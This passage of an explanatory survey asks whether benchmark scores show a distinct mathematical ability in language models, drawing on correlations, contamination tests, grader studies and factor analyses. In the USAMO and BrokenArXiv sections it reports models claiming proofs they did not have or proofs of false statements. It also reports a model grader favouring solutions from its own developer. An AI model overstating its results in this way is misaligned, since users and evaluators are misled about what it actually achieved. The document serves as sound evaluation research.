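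Models' scores on the mock AIME and FrontierMath correlate, even though the old version of FrontierMath had many faulty problems. Some models are exceptions. OpenAI's o1-mini, at its high setting, solved more of the mock AIME than GPT-4.1 did (47% versus 38%) but less of FrontierMath (1% versus 6%).

The general index predicts this agreement almost exactly. Across the same 43 entries, the index has a rank correlation of about 0.96 with the mock AIME and 0.93 with FrontierMath. If a single factor fully explained the correlation between the two benchmarks, and the index measured that factor perfectly, they should correlate at 0.96 × 0.93 = 0.89, which matches the observed correlation. At face value, a separate math factor isn't needed to explain it.

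But both benchmarks are also inputs to the index. Epoch AI fitted this version of the index to 1,123 scores from 147 models, an average of fewer than eight scores per model, so the math benchmarks probably carry considerable weight. An index built partly from math scores will absorb part of any math factor. A fairer test would use an index built without math benchmarks.

GSM8K is harder to compare with the other math benchmarks because no model in the table has scores on both GSM8K and FrontierMath, and only five have scores on both GSM8K and the mock AIME. The rank correlation for those five is −0.26, but it isn't meaningful because GSM8K was too easy and the mock AIME too hard to separate the models well. All five scored between 82% and 92% on GSM8K and between 1% and 7% on the mock AIME, where six points are worth fewer than three questions.

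*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the model-benchmark pairs had no score. Eight benchmarks had enough overlap to compare, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, with a mean of 0.82. The lowest, 0.42, was between MATH and WinoGrande, a test of common sense. GSM8K and BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, had one of the two highest correlations, 0.96.

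The correlation between GSM8K and MATH can be recovered from another part of Krakauer's analysis, which covers the 19 models with scores on all of GSM8K, MATH, MMLU, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and HumanEval a set of short programming tasks. Krakauer broke the correlations down into principal components, which are weighted sums of the scores chosen to capture as much of their variance as possible. The correlation between two benchmarks is the sum, over the components, of the component's variance times the two benchmarks' weights. For GSM8K and MATH, the first two components give

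4.50 × 0.44 × 0.44 − 0.33 × 0.62 × 0.43 = 0.78

and the others are too small to change the result much. The same calculation puts the correlation with MMLU at about 0.9 for both GSM8K and MATH. GSM8K comes out closest to HumanEval and MATH closest to GPQA Diamond, at about 0.95 in each case. By Campbell and Fiske's standard this is a failure of discriminant validity, because two tests of mathematics agree less with each other than with a test of general knowledge.

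Differences in difficulty could produce this result. GSM8K and HumanEval are easier than MATH and GPQA Diamond, and a Pearson correlation falls when one benchmark stops separating the best models while the other still does. Krakauer interprets the grouping as a division between fluent execution and reasoning, but the data fit either explanation. With only 19 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.78 runs from about 0.50 to 0.91.

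Correlations from smaller samples are even less reliable. Krakauer reports that the mean correlation among four benchmarks was 0.90 for models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 0.43 for the four models released since September 2024. With four models, a single correlation of 0.43 is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.9 to 0.98, and Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm a change in structure.

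Correlations over all models can also hide consistent differences between developers. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) used separate indices for the two subjects and found that Anthropic's Claude models scored higher on software engineering, and lower on math, than their scores on a general index would predict. The software engineering advantage lasted through most generations, while the math shortfall may be narrowing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the opposite profile. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, it set a record of 170 on the math index but scored 164 on the software index, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 167.

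Narrower factors would produce differences like these, but they do not show that any of those factors is mathematical. The general index includes software engineering benchmarks, so models that are unusually good at programming score higher on it, and their math scores look low by comparison. A coding factor alone could therefore explain why Claude seems weak at math.

### The same models on every benchmark

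Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, avoided missing scores by doing their own testing. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, using at most 1,000 questions from each. Seventeen of the benchmarks test capabilities and 39 test safety, such as whether a model refuses dangerous requests. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it is supposed to measure. For benchmarks taken from HELM, an earlier collection of evaluations, they used HELM's categories where these existed. They grouped the rest themselves, based on what each benchmark was claimed to measure in its original paper. The capability labels were reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation.

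They then removed eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings. Four were saturated, and the other four ranked three models differently from HELM, apparently because the scores depended on whether a model formatted its answer correctly. One of these, bAbI, included an instruction to reply with a single word, although 52 of its 1,000 questions asked for a two-step route. A model that followed the instruction got those questions wrong, and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

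For the remaining 48 benchmarks, the researchers compared the average rank correlation between benchmarks with the same label and between benchmarks with different labels. Excluding summarisation, which was distinct, the difference for capability benchmarks was 0.00. It was −0.01 among models released before October 2024 and zero among later ones. Two reasoning benchmarks ranked the models no more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did.

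A second analysis used the answers to individual questions. The researchers modelled the probability that AI model m answers question i correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₘ − bᵢ))

where θₘ is the model's level on an unobserved trait and bᵢ is the difficulty of the question. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this equation once with a single trait for both, and once with a separate trait for each. They hid a fifth of the answers and checked which version predicted them better. Their measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one.

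If reasoning and knowledge are different abilities, separate traits should help most when a pair contains one benchmark of each. Instead, they helped most for two reasoning benchmarks, raising the AUC by 0.016, compared with 0.011 for one of each and 0.002 for two knowledge benchmarks. The method can detect a clear separation, as it did between refusal of dangerous requests and needless refusal of safe ones. Separate traits raised the AUC by 0.062 when a pair contained one benchmark of each, compared with 0.021 for two dangerous-request benchmarks and 0.010 for two safe-request benchmarks.

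Some benchmarks seemed to be mislabeled. BBQ, a test of social bias, asks questions such as which of two gym-goers, a man and a woman, is strong, when the passage gives no way to tell. A model may choose the man because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), which audits benchmarks question by question, similarly notes that a BBQ question about age also requires the model to keep track of who is who.

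### The effect of answer format

Desai and colleagues also looked for method effects, which were very large among the bias benchmarks. Scores from one benchmark about different groups, such as BBQ's scores for gender and race, correlated more strongly than scores from different benchmarks about the same group, such as BBQ's and DecodingTrust's scores for gender. The average difference in correlation was 0.72.

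For the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, the researchers then predicted each pair's correlation from whether the two benchmarks shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that must match a key exactly, and free answers that a language model grades. The coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. When the researchers used only two formats, graded by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell slightly below zero.

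Format and concept are hard to separate in this sample, though, because only refusal benchmarks use a language model as grader, and all but one of them do. The exception, a multiple-choice test, grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of the other refusal tests. This supports the researchers' conclusion, but it is a single case.

The result is also only indirect evidence about mathematics. GSM8K and MATH both require a free-form answer that matches a key, and Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of this type did not form a group clearly separate from multiple-choice ones. The result therefore gives no direct evidence that math benchmarks agree because they share a format. The shared format is still a plausible explanation for some of the agreement, and comparing math benchmarks with non-mathematical ones that use the same format would test it.

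### Why the averages reveal little about mathematics

Desai and colleagues had no category for mathematics and filed GSM8K and MATH under reasoning, along with law-school admission questions, legal arguments, common-sense inference, synthetic reasoning puzzles and two tasks about structured data. These eight benchmarks form 28 pairs, only one of which consists of two math benchmarks. A sizeable math factor could therefore exist without visibly changing the average correlation for reasoning. If the math pair correlated 0.20 more strongly than the others, the average would rise by 0.20 / 28, or less than 0.01.

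This may also explain why Epoch AI found a gap and Desai and colleagues did not. Epoch AI separated math and coding from other reasoning, so any correlation specific to math would count towards its figure for benchmarks in the same category. The two results are compatible with a modest math factor, but Epoch AI's gap could equally come from coding benchmarks, unequal loadings or shared test conditions.

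The MATH scores were also imprecise because the sample contained only 30 MATH questions. A score of 50% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. For example, in the researchers' own check, Llama 2 70B and the much smaller Llama 2 7B both scored 10% on MATH. In HELM, which used the versions without chat training, the 70B model scored 26% and the 7B model 11%.

The small sample also weakens the question-level test. When two benchmarks differed in length, the researchers cut the longer one to match the shorter, so every comparison with MATH used 30 questions from each benchmark. After they set aside a fifth of the answers, only about 24 per model remained to estimate a trait. Estimates from so few answers are noisy, which puts the two-trait version at a disadvantage even if there really are two traits.

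The instructions also differed, because models had to write a short step-by-step solution before the answer on GSM8K but had to give only the final answer on MATH. Many models do much better at mathematics when they can write out their working, so the two rankings may reflect partly different skills. A weak correlation between them would therefore be poor evidence against a common mathematical ability.

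The researchers did not remove the general factor, and they acknowledge this limitation. Unequal loadings on that factor can look like a math factor, as in case B, but they can also hide a real one. Suppose two math tests load 0.7 on the general factor and 0.4 on a math factor, while a knowledge test loads 0.95 on the general factor alone. The math tests correlate with each other at 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65, and with the knowledge test at 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.67. Comparing these correlations would suggest that math is not a distinct ability, although the math factor is as strong as in case A. The high correlations of GSM8K and MATH with MMLU in Krakauer's data could have the same cause.

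Desai and colleagues suggest subtracting the scores predicted by the first principal component from each benchmark's actual scores, and comparing what is left. They have released the scores of all 53 models, including those on GSM8K, MATH and five knowledge benchmarks, so other researchers can make this comparison for mathematics.

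## How math benchmarks compare with one another

Kearns framed the question of a separate mathematical ability around MATH and FrontierMath. These are a poor pair to correlate because by the time any model could solve more than a few FrontierMath problems, the leading models were getting nearly all of MATH right. Scores on tests of similar difficulty correlate much better. In 2025, the models that scored highest on final answers also scored highest on written proofs, although they did far worse on the proofs.

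### A ceiling on one test and a floor on the other

The best models solved about 5% of MATH when it came out in 2021 and more than 90% by 2024, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. FrontierMath appeared in 2024, and Scientific American reports that the best traditional language model Epoch AI tried on such questions solved less than 2%. The FrontierMath record had reached 40.7% by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

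Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) gives scores for 60 models and settings on a sample of 500 MATH problems. The table compares three of these scores with Epoch AI's scores on the old version of FrontierMath. The two FrontierMath scores for Gemini come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Vals AI and Epoch AI tested different releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Model | MATH 500 | FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 (old version) |
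|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.2% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.2% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.4% | 38% |

As in the earlier example with invented scores, the rank correlation is 1 but the Pearson correlation is much lower, at 0.69. Gemini 3 Pro scored almost four times as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro on FrontierMath, but only 1.2 points, or six questions, higher on MATH. A score near 96% on MATH's 500 questions has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so MATH barely separates these two models.

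Adding a fourth model, OpenAI's o3-mini, lowers the Pearson correlation to 0.55 and the rank correlation to 0.8. The model scored 91.8% on MATH 500 and, in OpenAI's own test, 32% on FrontierMath. But OpenAI's FrontierMath scores are not comparable with the others. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computation, or that the scores may differ because OpenAI used a set of 180 problems and Epoch AI used a set of 290.

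Technical failures also lowered some models' scores. Epoch AI marked 21 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 290 problems wrong because its requests to the model kept failing. Grok 4, which scored 96.2% on MATH 500, got 2% on Tier 4, but errors of this kind affected 8 of the 48 problems.

Even with perfect testing, two benchmarks that measure the same ability can correlate poorly if one is much harder. For single questions, Desai and colleagues used the equation P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)). Suppose every question on an easy benchmark has difficulty b = 0, every question on a hard one has b = 6, and five models differ only in their level θ on one trait.

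| Level θ | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 98% | 12% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 88% |

One trait determines every score, yet the Pearson correlation is 0.58. The rank correlation is 1 only because these are expected scores, which exclude chance. On a real test of 500 easy questions, the two best models would together miss one or two questions, so their order would depend on chance.

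Replacing each score p with its log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), makes the relation linear and brings the correlation in this example back to 1. For GPT-4.1 and the two Gemini models, it raises the correlation from 0.69 to 0.83. But the method magnifies chance errors near 0% and 100%, and it can't separate models that a saturated test doesn't separate.

### Where the two benchmarks stand now

Vals AI no longer runs MATH 500 on new models. In its last table, from January 2026, the top 13 entries are within 2.2 points of one another, and 26 of the 60 are above 90%. Because the questions have been public for years, Vals AI also asks whether models have trained on them.

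FrontierMath is close to the same state. In *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd puts the best score at 94% by September 2026. On the corrected version of Tier 4, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. Tier 4 has only 41 private problems, each worth 2.4 points, so GPT-6 Astra missed one.

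In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. The final count was higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 123 corrected and 5 removed problems in Tiers 1 to 3 (43% of the old set), and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4 (38%).

A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the answer key is wrong, so such errors lower the highest possible score. In October 2025, before the review, Epoch AI estimated that models of the time could solve less than 70% of FrontierMath, even when pooling many attempts by many models. Some of the remaining problems may have been out of reach because they were faulty.

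The errors seem to have affected comparisons between models less than the scores themselves. Correcting them raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Some errors, however, affected only the strongest models. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a fault in its grading of one Tier 4 problem that only GPT-5 Pro and versions of GPT-5.2 had solved. Such a fault narrows the gap in scores between the best models and the rest, and weakens any correlation with another test.

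ArXivMath is a better match for FrontierMath. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues describe it in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), along with the other tests on their platform, MathArena. For each new edition of ArXivMath, a language model searches recent research papers for results with a single exact answer and turns them into questions, which a person then checks. Across the 28 models with scores on both tests, ArXivMath and FrontierMath Tier 4 have a Pearson correlation of 0.95 (95% interval about 0.89 to 0.98).

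Dekoninck and colleagues offer this figure as evidence that using a language model to write questions has not biased their test, since mathematicians wrote FrontierMath. It is good evidence for that, but weak evidence of a math factor, because they give no correlation with a non-mathematical test for the same 28 models. Both tests also require an exact final answer and let models run Python, although MathArena introduced such tools only in August 2026.

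### The same mathematics in new problems

Two public tests may also agree because models have memorised answers. Researchers have checked for memorisation by writing new problems that need the same mathematics as the old ones. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to GSM8K on the number of steps, the size of the answers and the share that people could solve.

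Some models at the time scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while many of the leading ones scored almost the same on both. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This suggests that some models had partly memorised GSM8K. But every model could still solve many problems it had never seen, so memorisation was not the main source of the scores.

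In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Accuracy generally fell when only the numbers changed, though not by much for the strongest models. It fell far more, by up to 65%, when the researchers added a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the correct total of 190.

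Memorised answers can't explain that mistake, since the models worked out a new number. A likelier cause is a habit from school-style word problems, in which almost every number matters. The mistake is as much in reading as in arithmetic. Andrew Bean, Ryan Kearns and colleagues point out in *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, that GSM8K tests other abilities, such as reading, along with mathematics. In the problem about Tina's soda, the arithmetic is trivial, and the main difficulty is keeping track of who drinks how many cans. Scores on GSM8K and a reading test could therefore correlate because both require reading, and scores on GSM8K and FrontierMath could correlate only weakly because FrontierMath depends less on reading.

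*MATH-Perturb* (2025), by Kaixuan Huang and colleagues, distinguishes between models remembering answers and remembering methods. The researchers rewrote 279 of the hardest MATH problems twice. They changed the numbers or wording in the simple version so that the original method still worked, and made a small change in the hard version that caused it to fail. On the hard version, OpenAI's o1-mini lost 16.5 points and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 12.9. The researchers found that models sometimes applied the familiar method without checking that it still worked. The size of these losses is hard to interpret because a problem that needs a new method may simply be harder.

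Memorised answers change the correlation between two tests only if some models gain more from them than others. If every model gained 5 points, the correlation would stay the same. Suppose the gains are unrelated to ability and have a standard deviation of 3 points. Among models whose GSM8K scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the gains would account for 3² / 20² = 2% of the variance. Among leading models, whose scores have a standard deviation of perhaps 5 points, they would account for 36%. If the same models had also memorised answers to the other test, those that gained more on one would tend to gain more on the other, which would raise the correlation for a reason unrelated to mathematics.

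New competitions help show whether leaked answers inflate scores, because a model can't have trained on a contest held after its release. When Mislav Balunović and colleagues launched MathArena in 2025, they compared results on old and new contests and found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024. ArXivMath now has a new edition nearly every month for the same purpose. Dekoninck and colleagues report that models almost always score about the same on editions from before and after their release, which suggests that leaked answers add little to ArXivMath scores.

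Individual results can still look suspicious, but the small number of questions makes them hard to interpret. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on MathArena, fell from 64.2% on the September 2026 edition to 45.7% on the October one, while GPT-6.1 Sol went from 91.5% to 90.4%. Each edition has about 50 questions, so Kimi's 18.5-point fall is slightly less than two standard errors, and the October questions seem to have been a little harder for every model.

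### Final answers and graded proofs

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) used a different scoring rule from tests that only change the numbers in a problem. It tested 11 reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which require full proofs. Each model tried every problem four times. Experts with olympiad experience scored each solution out of 7, and two of them graded each problem independently.

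The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Seven of the 11 models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always claimed to have solved it. Their most common errors were logical, such as unjustified steps, and they often treated an essential step as trivial.

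Eight of the 11 models also appear in Vals AI's table for MATH 500, though the two teams may have used different settings for some of them.

| Model | MATH 500 | USAMO 2025 (out of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.2% | 10.3 |
| o3 | 94.6% | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 92.2% | 2.0 |
| o3-mini | 91.8% | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Thinking) | 91.6% | 1.5 |
| Grok 3 | 89.8% | 2.0 |
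| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84.6% | 1.8 |

Average scores in the two columns are very different, but models' scores on the two tests can still be correlated. The same three models lead on both tests, and the rank correlation is 0.75, though with only eight models the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.95. The other five models score so close to zero on the olympiad that their order there means little. The three leaders were also among the newest models, which tend to do better at almost everything.

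The choice of grader made a much larger difference to the rankings. Petrov and colleagues had language models grade the same solutions, giving them the marking scheme and a correct solution. o3-mini gave its highest total, 23.8 points, to the model QwQ, which had earned 1.2 from the human experts. Across the 11 models, o3-mini's totals correlate with the human ones at only 0.18. o4-mini's totals correlate at 0.65, but it gave 41% more points to solutions from OpenAI models, relative to the human grades, than to others. All the graders scored the same solutions, so the disagreement comes entirely from the method of scoring.

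Scoring only the final answer also distorts results. In an example from Vals AI, a model had to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°. It correctly reduced this to 3 + cot²20° + cot²40° + cot²80° and gave the last three terms as about 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031. They add up to 9, but the model wrote 8, answered 11 instead of 12, and got no credit. A human grader with a marking scheme would probably have given it most of the points. Conversely, a model that guesses the right answer after trying a few small numbers gets full credit on the AIME but would get almost none for the same work on the USAMO.

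### Format, difficulty or a second skill

The poor proofs of early 2025 could mean either that proof-writing was a separate skill the models lacked, or that the USAMO was harder than the tests they had been doing well on. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* favoured the first explanation, and added that the main idea of an AIME problem is almost always obvious to someone who has seen enough of them. But that is partly an argument about difficulty, since a problem is easier when its main idea is obvious. The entry rules also suggest that the USAMO is harder, since students have to do well on the AIME before they can enter it.

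Epoch AI put problems from the AIME, the USAMO and the IMO on one difficulty scale by combining two existing sets of ratings. Public models in 2025 solved more than 95% of problems rated up to 5, and GPT-5 solved more than 67% of those rated 6 to 7. Difficulty alone would produce a steady fall like this. But most AIME problems are at the easy end, so difficulty is still largely tied to format.

Some of the models' errors in *Proof or Bluff?* clearly came from the format. Developers often train models by rewarding a correct final answer in a box, as on MATH. Many models boxed an answer at the USAMO although most of the problems had no final answer. Problem 5 asked for all positive integers k that make a certain expression a whole number for every n. QwQ correctly found that every even k works, then wrongly concluded that the answer had to be a single integer and submitted 2. It had done the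 mathematics needed for a correct final answer, but a habit from final-answer tests led it to submit the wrong one.

The gap at this level closed quickly. By May 2025 Google had announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think, an extended-reasoning version of the model, had solved a medium-hard problem from the same USAMO. Epoch AI argued that older models had already seemed close to this level, so the gold-medal scores at the IMO that summer revealed less new ability than people assumed. The official juries of two university contests, the Putnam and the Miklós Schweitzer, later graded AI solutions for MathArena. By late 2026 Dekoninck and colleagues had retired those tests, the 2026 USAMO and all their other competitions because of saturation and contamination.

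Quick progress on proofs could have happened whether finding answers and writing proofs are one skill or two. The models may have needed only a little practice in setting out proofs, or developers may have trained proof-writing as a separate skill, which they had good reason to do after the USAMO results. A better test would give each model the same problems twice, once for a final answer and once for a full proof, and check whether models that get the same number of answers right consistently differ in the quality of their proofs.

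### Proofs at research level

MathArena's current tests come closest to such a comparison, though they use different problems for each task. In ArXivMath, models give final answers. In ArXivLean, they write formal proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. In BrokenArXiv, they are asked to prove a false claim, and get 3 points for pointing out that it is false, 2 for admitting failure, 1 for proving a different claim without saying so, and 0 for claiming a proof. These are the percentage scores on the September 2026 editions.

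| Model | ArXivMath | BrokenArXiv | ArXivLean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.5 | 82.7 | 35.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.7 | 49.7 | 39.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1 | 76.7 | 47.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.2 | 63.5 | 17.0 |

The three strongest models on ArXivMath rank in reverse order on ArXivLean. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that Claude Opus 5.5's programming skill might help it with formal proofs. If so, ArXivLean is partly a test of coding and would correlate with coding benchmarks for that reason. But Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6.1 Sol by only six of the 53 problems, which could be chance. The low scores also reflect the difficulty of writing Lean code. A reviewer had to remove statements whose proofs would be impractical to formalise, because models scored near zero without that step.

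Model rankings on BrokenArXiv match those on the final-answer test even less closely. Gemini 4 Argon is second on ArXivMath but last of the four on BrokenArXiv, below the 66.7% that a model would get by always admitting failure. Honesty about failing to find a proof may be a different trait from the ability to find one. This honesty has improved a great deal since the 2025 USAMO test. In 168 responses to the August 2026 edition of BrokenArXiv, GPT-6 Astra never claimed to have proved a false statement. It identified the statement as false 77 times and said that it could not find a proof the other 91 times.

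In 2026, First Proof collected research-level problems from many areas of mathematics and paid human experts to grade the proofs. Scientific American reports that it limited the entrants to ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three systems from university groups in order to test publicly available models. The headline grade was a C. That is well below the best models' current scores on FrontierMath, but First Proof tested different models on different problems.

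Epoch AI's newest test, *FrontierMath Erdős*, consists of 68 open problems that Adamczewski and Bloom chose from a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved all but one of the private Tier 4 problems, solved two of the 68 (3%). Like FrontierMath in 2024, the new test is still too hard to give a useful correlation with any other.

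## Searches for underlying factors

In an exploratory search, researchers look for factors in a table of correlations without deciding beforehand which benchmarks belong together. If models differ in a distinct mathematical ability, a search might find a factor on which only math benchmarks load. None of the searches since 2023 has found one, but most included only one or two math benchmarks, which is too few to reveal such a factor.

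### From correlations to factors

The two main methods are principal component analysis and exploratory factor analysis. Both start from the correlation matrix, the table of correlations between every pair of tests. Case A, with its two math tests and two history tests, gives this matrix:

| | M1 | M2 | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| M2 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
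| H1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.80 |
| H2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1 |

Principal component analysis finds the weights, with squares that add up to 1, for which the weighted sum of the scores has the largest variance. These weights satisfy

Rw = λw

where R is the correlation matrix, w is the list of weights and λ, the eigenvalue, is the variance of the weighted sum. In case A the best weights are 0.5 for every test. Each row of the matrix then gives 0.5 × (1 + 0.80 + 0.64 + 0.64) = 0.5 × 3.08, so the eigenvalue is 3.08. The four tests have a total variance of 4, and this component captures 77% of it. The next component has to be uncorrelated with the first. It gives the math tests weights of 0.5 and the history tests −0.5, and its eigenvalue of 0.52 is 13% of the total. The last two components have eigenvalues of 0.20 each.

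Principal components capture all the variance in the scores, including random error and anything peculiar to a single test. Factor analysis models only the variance that tests share. In principal axis factoring, one common version, researchers replace the 1s on the diagonal of the matrix with estimates of each test's shared variance, which is 0.80 in case A. The eigenvalues then fall to 2.88, 0.32, 0 and 0. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied both methods to the scores of 60 language models and found that a single benchmark dominated several of the principal components. Researchers can learn little about abilities from such a component, because no other benchmark shares it.

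A correlation matrix has one eigenvalue per test, so researchers need a rule for how many components to keep. Under Kaiser's rule, they keep components with eigenvalues above 1, which capture more variance than a single test has. In parallel analysis, they generate random, unrelated scores for the same number of models and tests, and keep only the components whose eigenvalues exceed those from the random scores. This guards against patterns that arise by chance in small samples.

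Both rules can miss a real math factor. In case A they would keep only the first component, because the second has an eigenvalue below 1 (0.52). The first component takes 3.08 of the total variance of 4, which leaves only 0.92 for the other three combined. Testing more models would not help, because the eigenvalues of random scores all approach 1 as the sample grows. Parallel analysis works better on shared variance alone, because the eigenvalues of random scores then approach 0. The second eigenvalue in case A is then 0.32, which would stand out from chance in a large enough sample.

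### One large factor or two moderate ones

Even researchers who agree on the number of factors can disagree about what the factors are. In the factor model x = Lf + e, let T be any rotation, meaning a matrix for which TTᵀ is the identity. Then

Lf = (LT)(Tᵀf)

so the loadings LT and the factors Tᵀf predict exactly the same scores as L and f. The table shows three descriptions of case A, each with two factors.

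| | Loadings of math tests | Loadings of history tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrotated | 0.85 and 0.28 | 0.85 and −0.28 | 72% and 8% |
| Rotated by 45° | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.40 and 0.80 | 40% and 40% |
| Correlated factors | 0.89 and 0 | 0 and 0.89 | 80% together |

The two math tests correlate at 0.85² + 0.28² = 0.80 in the unrotated version and at 0.80² + 0.40² = 0.80 in the rotated one. A math test and a history test correlate at 0.64 in both. Yet a researcher using the unrotated version could report a dominant general factor with a small remainder, while one using the rotated version could report equally important math and history factors. In the third version, the math and history factors correlate at 0.80. All three versions fit the data equally well, as does the original description of case A, which has a general factor and two narrower ones.

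Researchers usually choose the rotation that makes the factors easiest to name. Varimax, a popular method, finds factors on which some tests load heavily and the rest hardly at all. In this example, it would produce the 45° rotation. Oblimin is similar but lets the factors correlate. Both methods tend to split a general factor into factors for separate groups of tests, while unrotated components tend to show a general factor. The percentage of variance that a study reports for its largest factor therefore depends partly on whether and how the factors were rotated.

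Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, fixed the rotation by assumption. They analysed 285 models on 12 benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and chose four dimensions. They required scores on the hardest level of MATH to depend on only one dimension. They did the same for the other three dimensions, using tests of instruction following, common sense and varied reasoning.

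The result includes a mathematical dimension because the researchers specified one. However, they did not force GSM8K to load on it, so its strong loading is some evidence of convergence. MMLU also loaded strongly, which the researchers attribute to its science and math questions. GSM8K was in the first version of the leaderboard and MATH in the second, and only 98 models appear in both.

### Mathematics as part of something broader

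Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) carried out one of the earliest searches in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, using 29 models and 27 tasks from HELM. They chose three factors by the Hull method, which balances fit against the number of factors, and rotated them with oblimin. They interpreted the factors as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning, which together explained 82% of the variance.

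GSM8K loaded on the reasoning factor at 0.96 and MATH at 0.86. But TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and BBQ, which tests for social bias, loaded highest, at 1.03 and 1.01. Loadings can exceed 1 when factors correlate. CivilComments, which tests whether models recognise toxic comments, loaded at 0.83. GSM8K passed the test of convergent validity because it correlated at 0.96 with MATH, but it failed the test of discriminant validity because it correlated at 0.97 with BBQ.

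The model also fitted poorly, with a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.70. This index measures how much better a model reproduces the correlations than a model that treats all the tests as unrelated. A perfect fit scores 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues expected a poor fit because the sample was so small. They repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples and again found three factors, with both math tests on the same factor as BBQ and TruthfulQA.

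A bigger problem is that the reasoning factor depends mostly on two models. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it. The next best model scored 1.04, and the other 26 scored between −0.60 and 0.61. These two models account for 78% of the variance in the scores. Any test, whether of arithmetic or stereotypes, would load on the factor if the two InstructGPT models did well on it and the others did badly.

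*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied principal component analysis to the benchmark scores of 77 base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The first component, roughly an average of all eight benchmarks, captured nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three captured about 97%. The second component, which the researchers called reasoning, emphasised mathematics and coding together. The third mainly reflected programming, perhaps because the sample included models trained specifically on code, such as StarCoder.

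GSM8K was the only math benchmark in this sample. Rotating the second and third components might produce an axis that GSM8K dominates, but an axis for one benchmark cannot show what math benchmarks have in common. Kearns also argues that factors like those of Burnell and Ruan are often proxies for model size.

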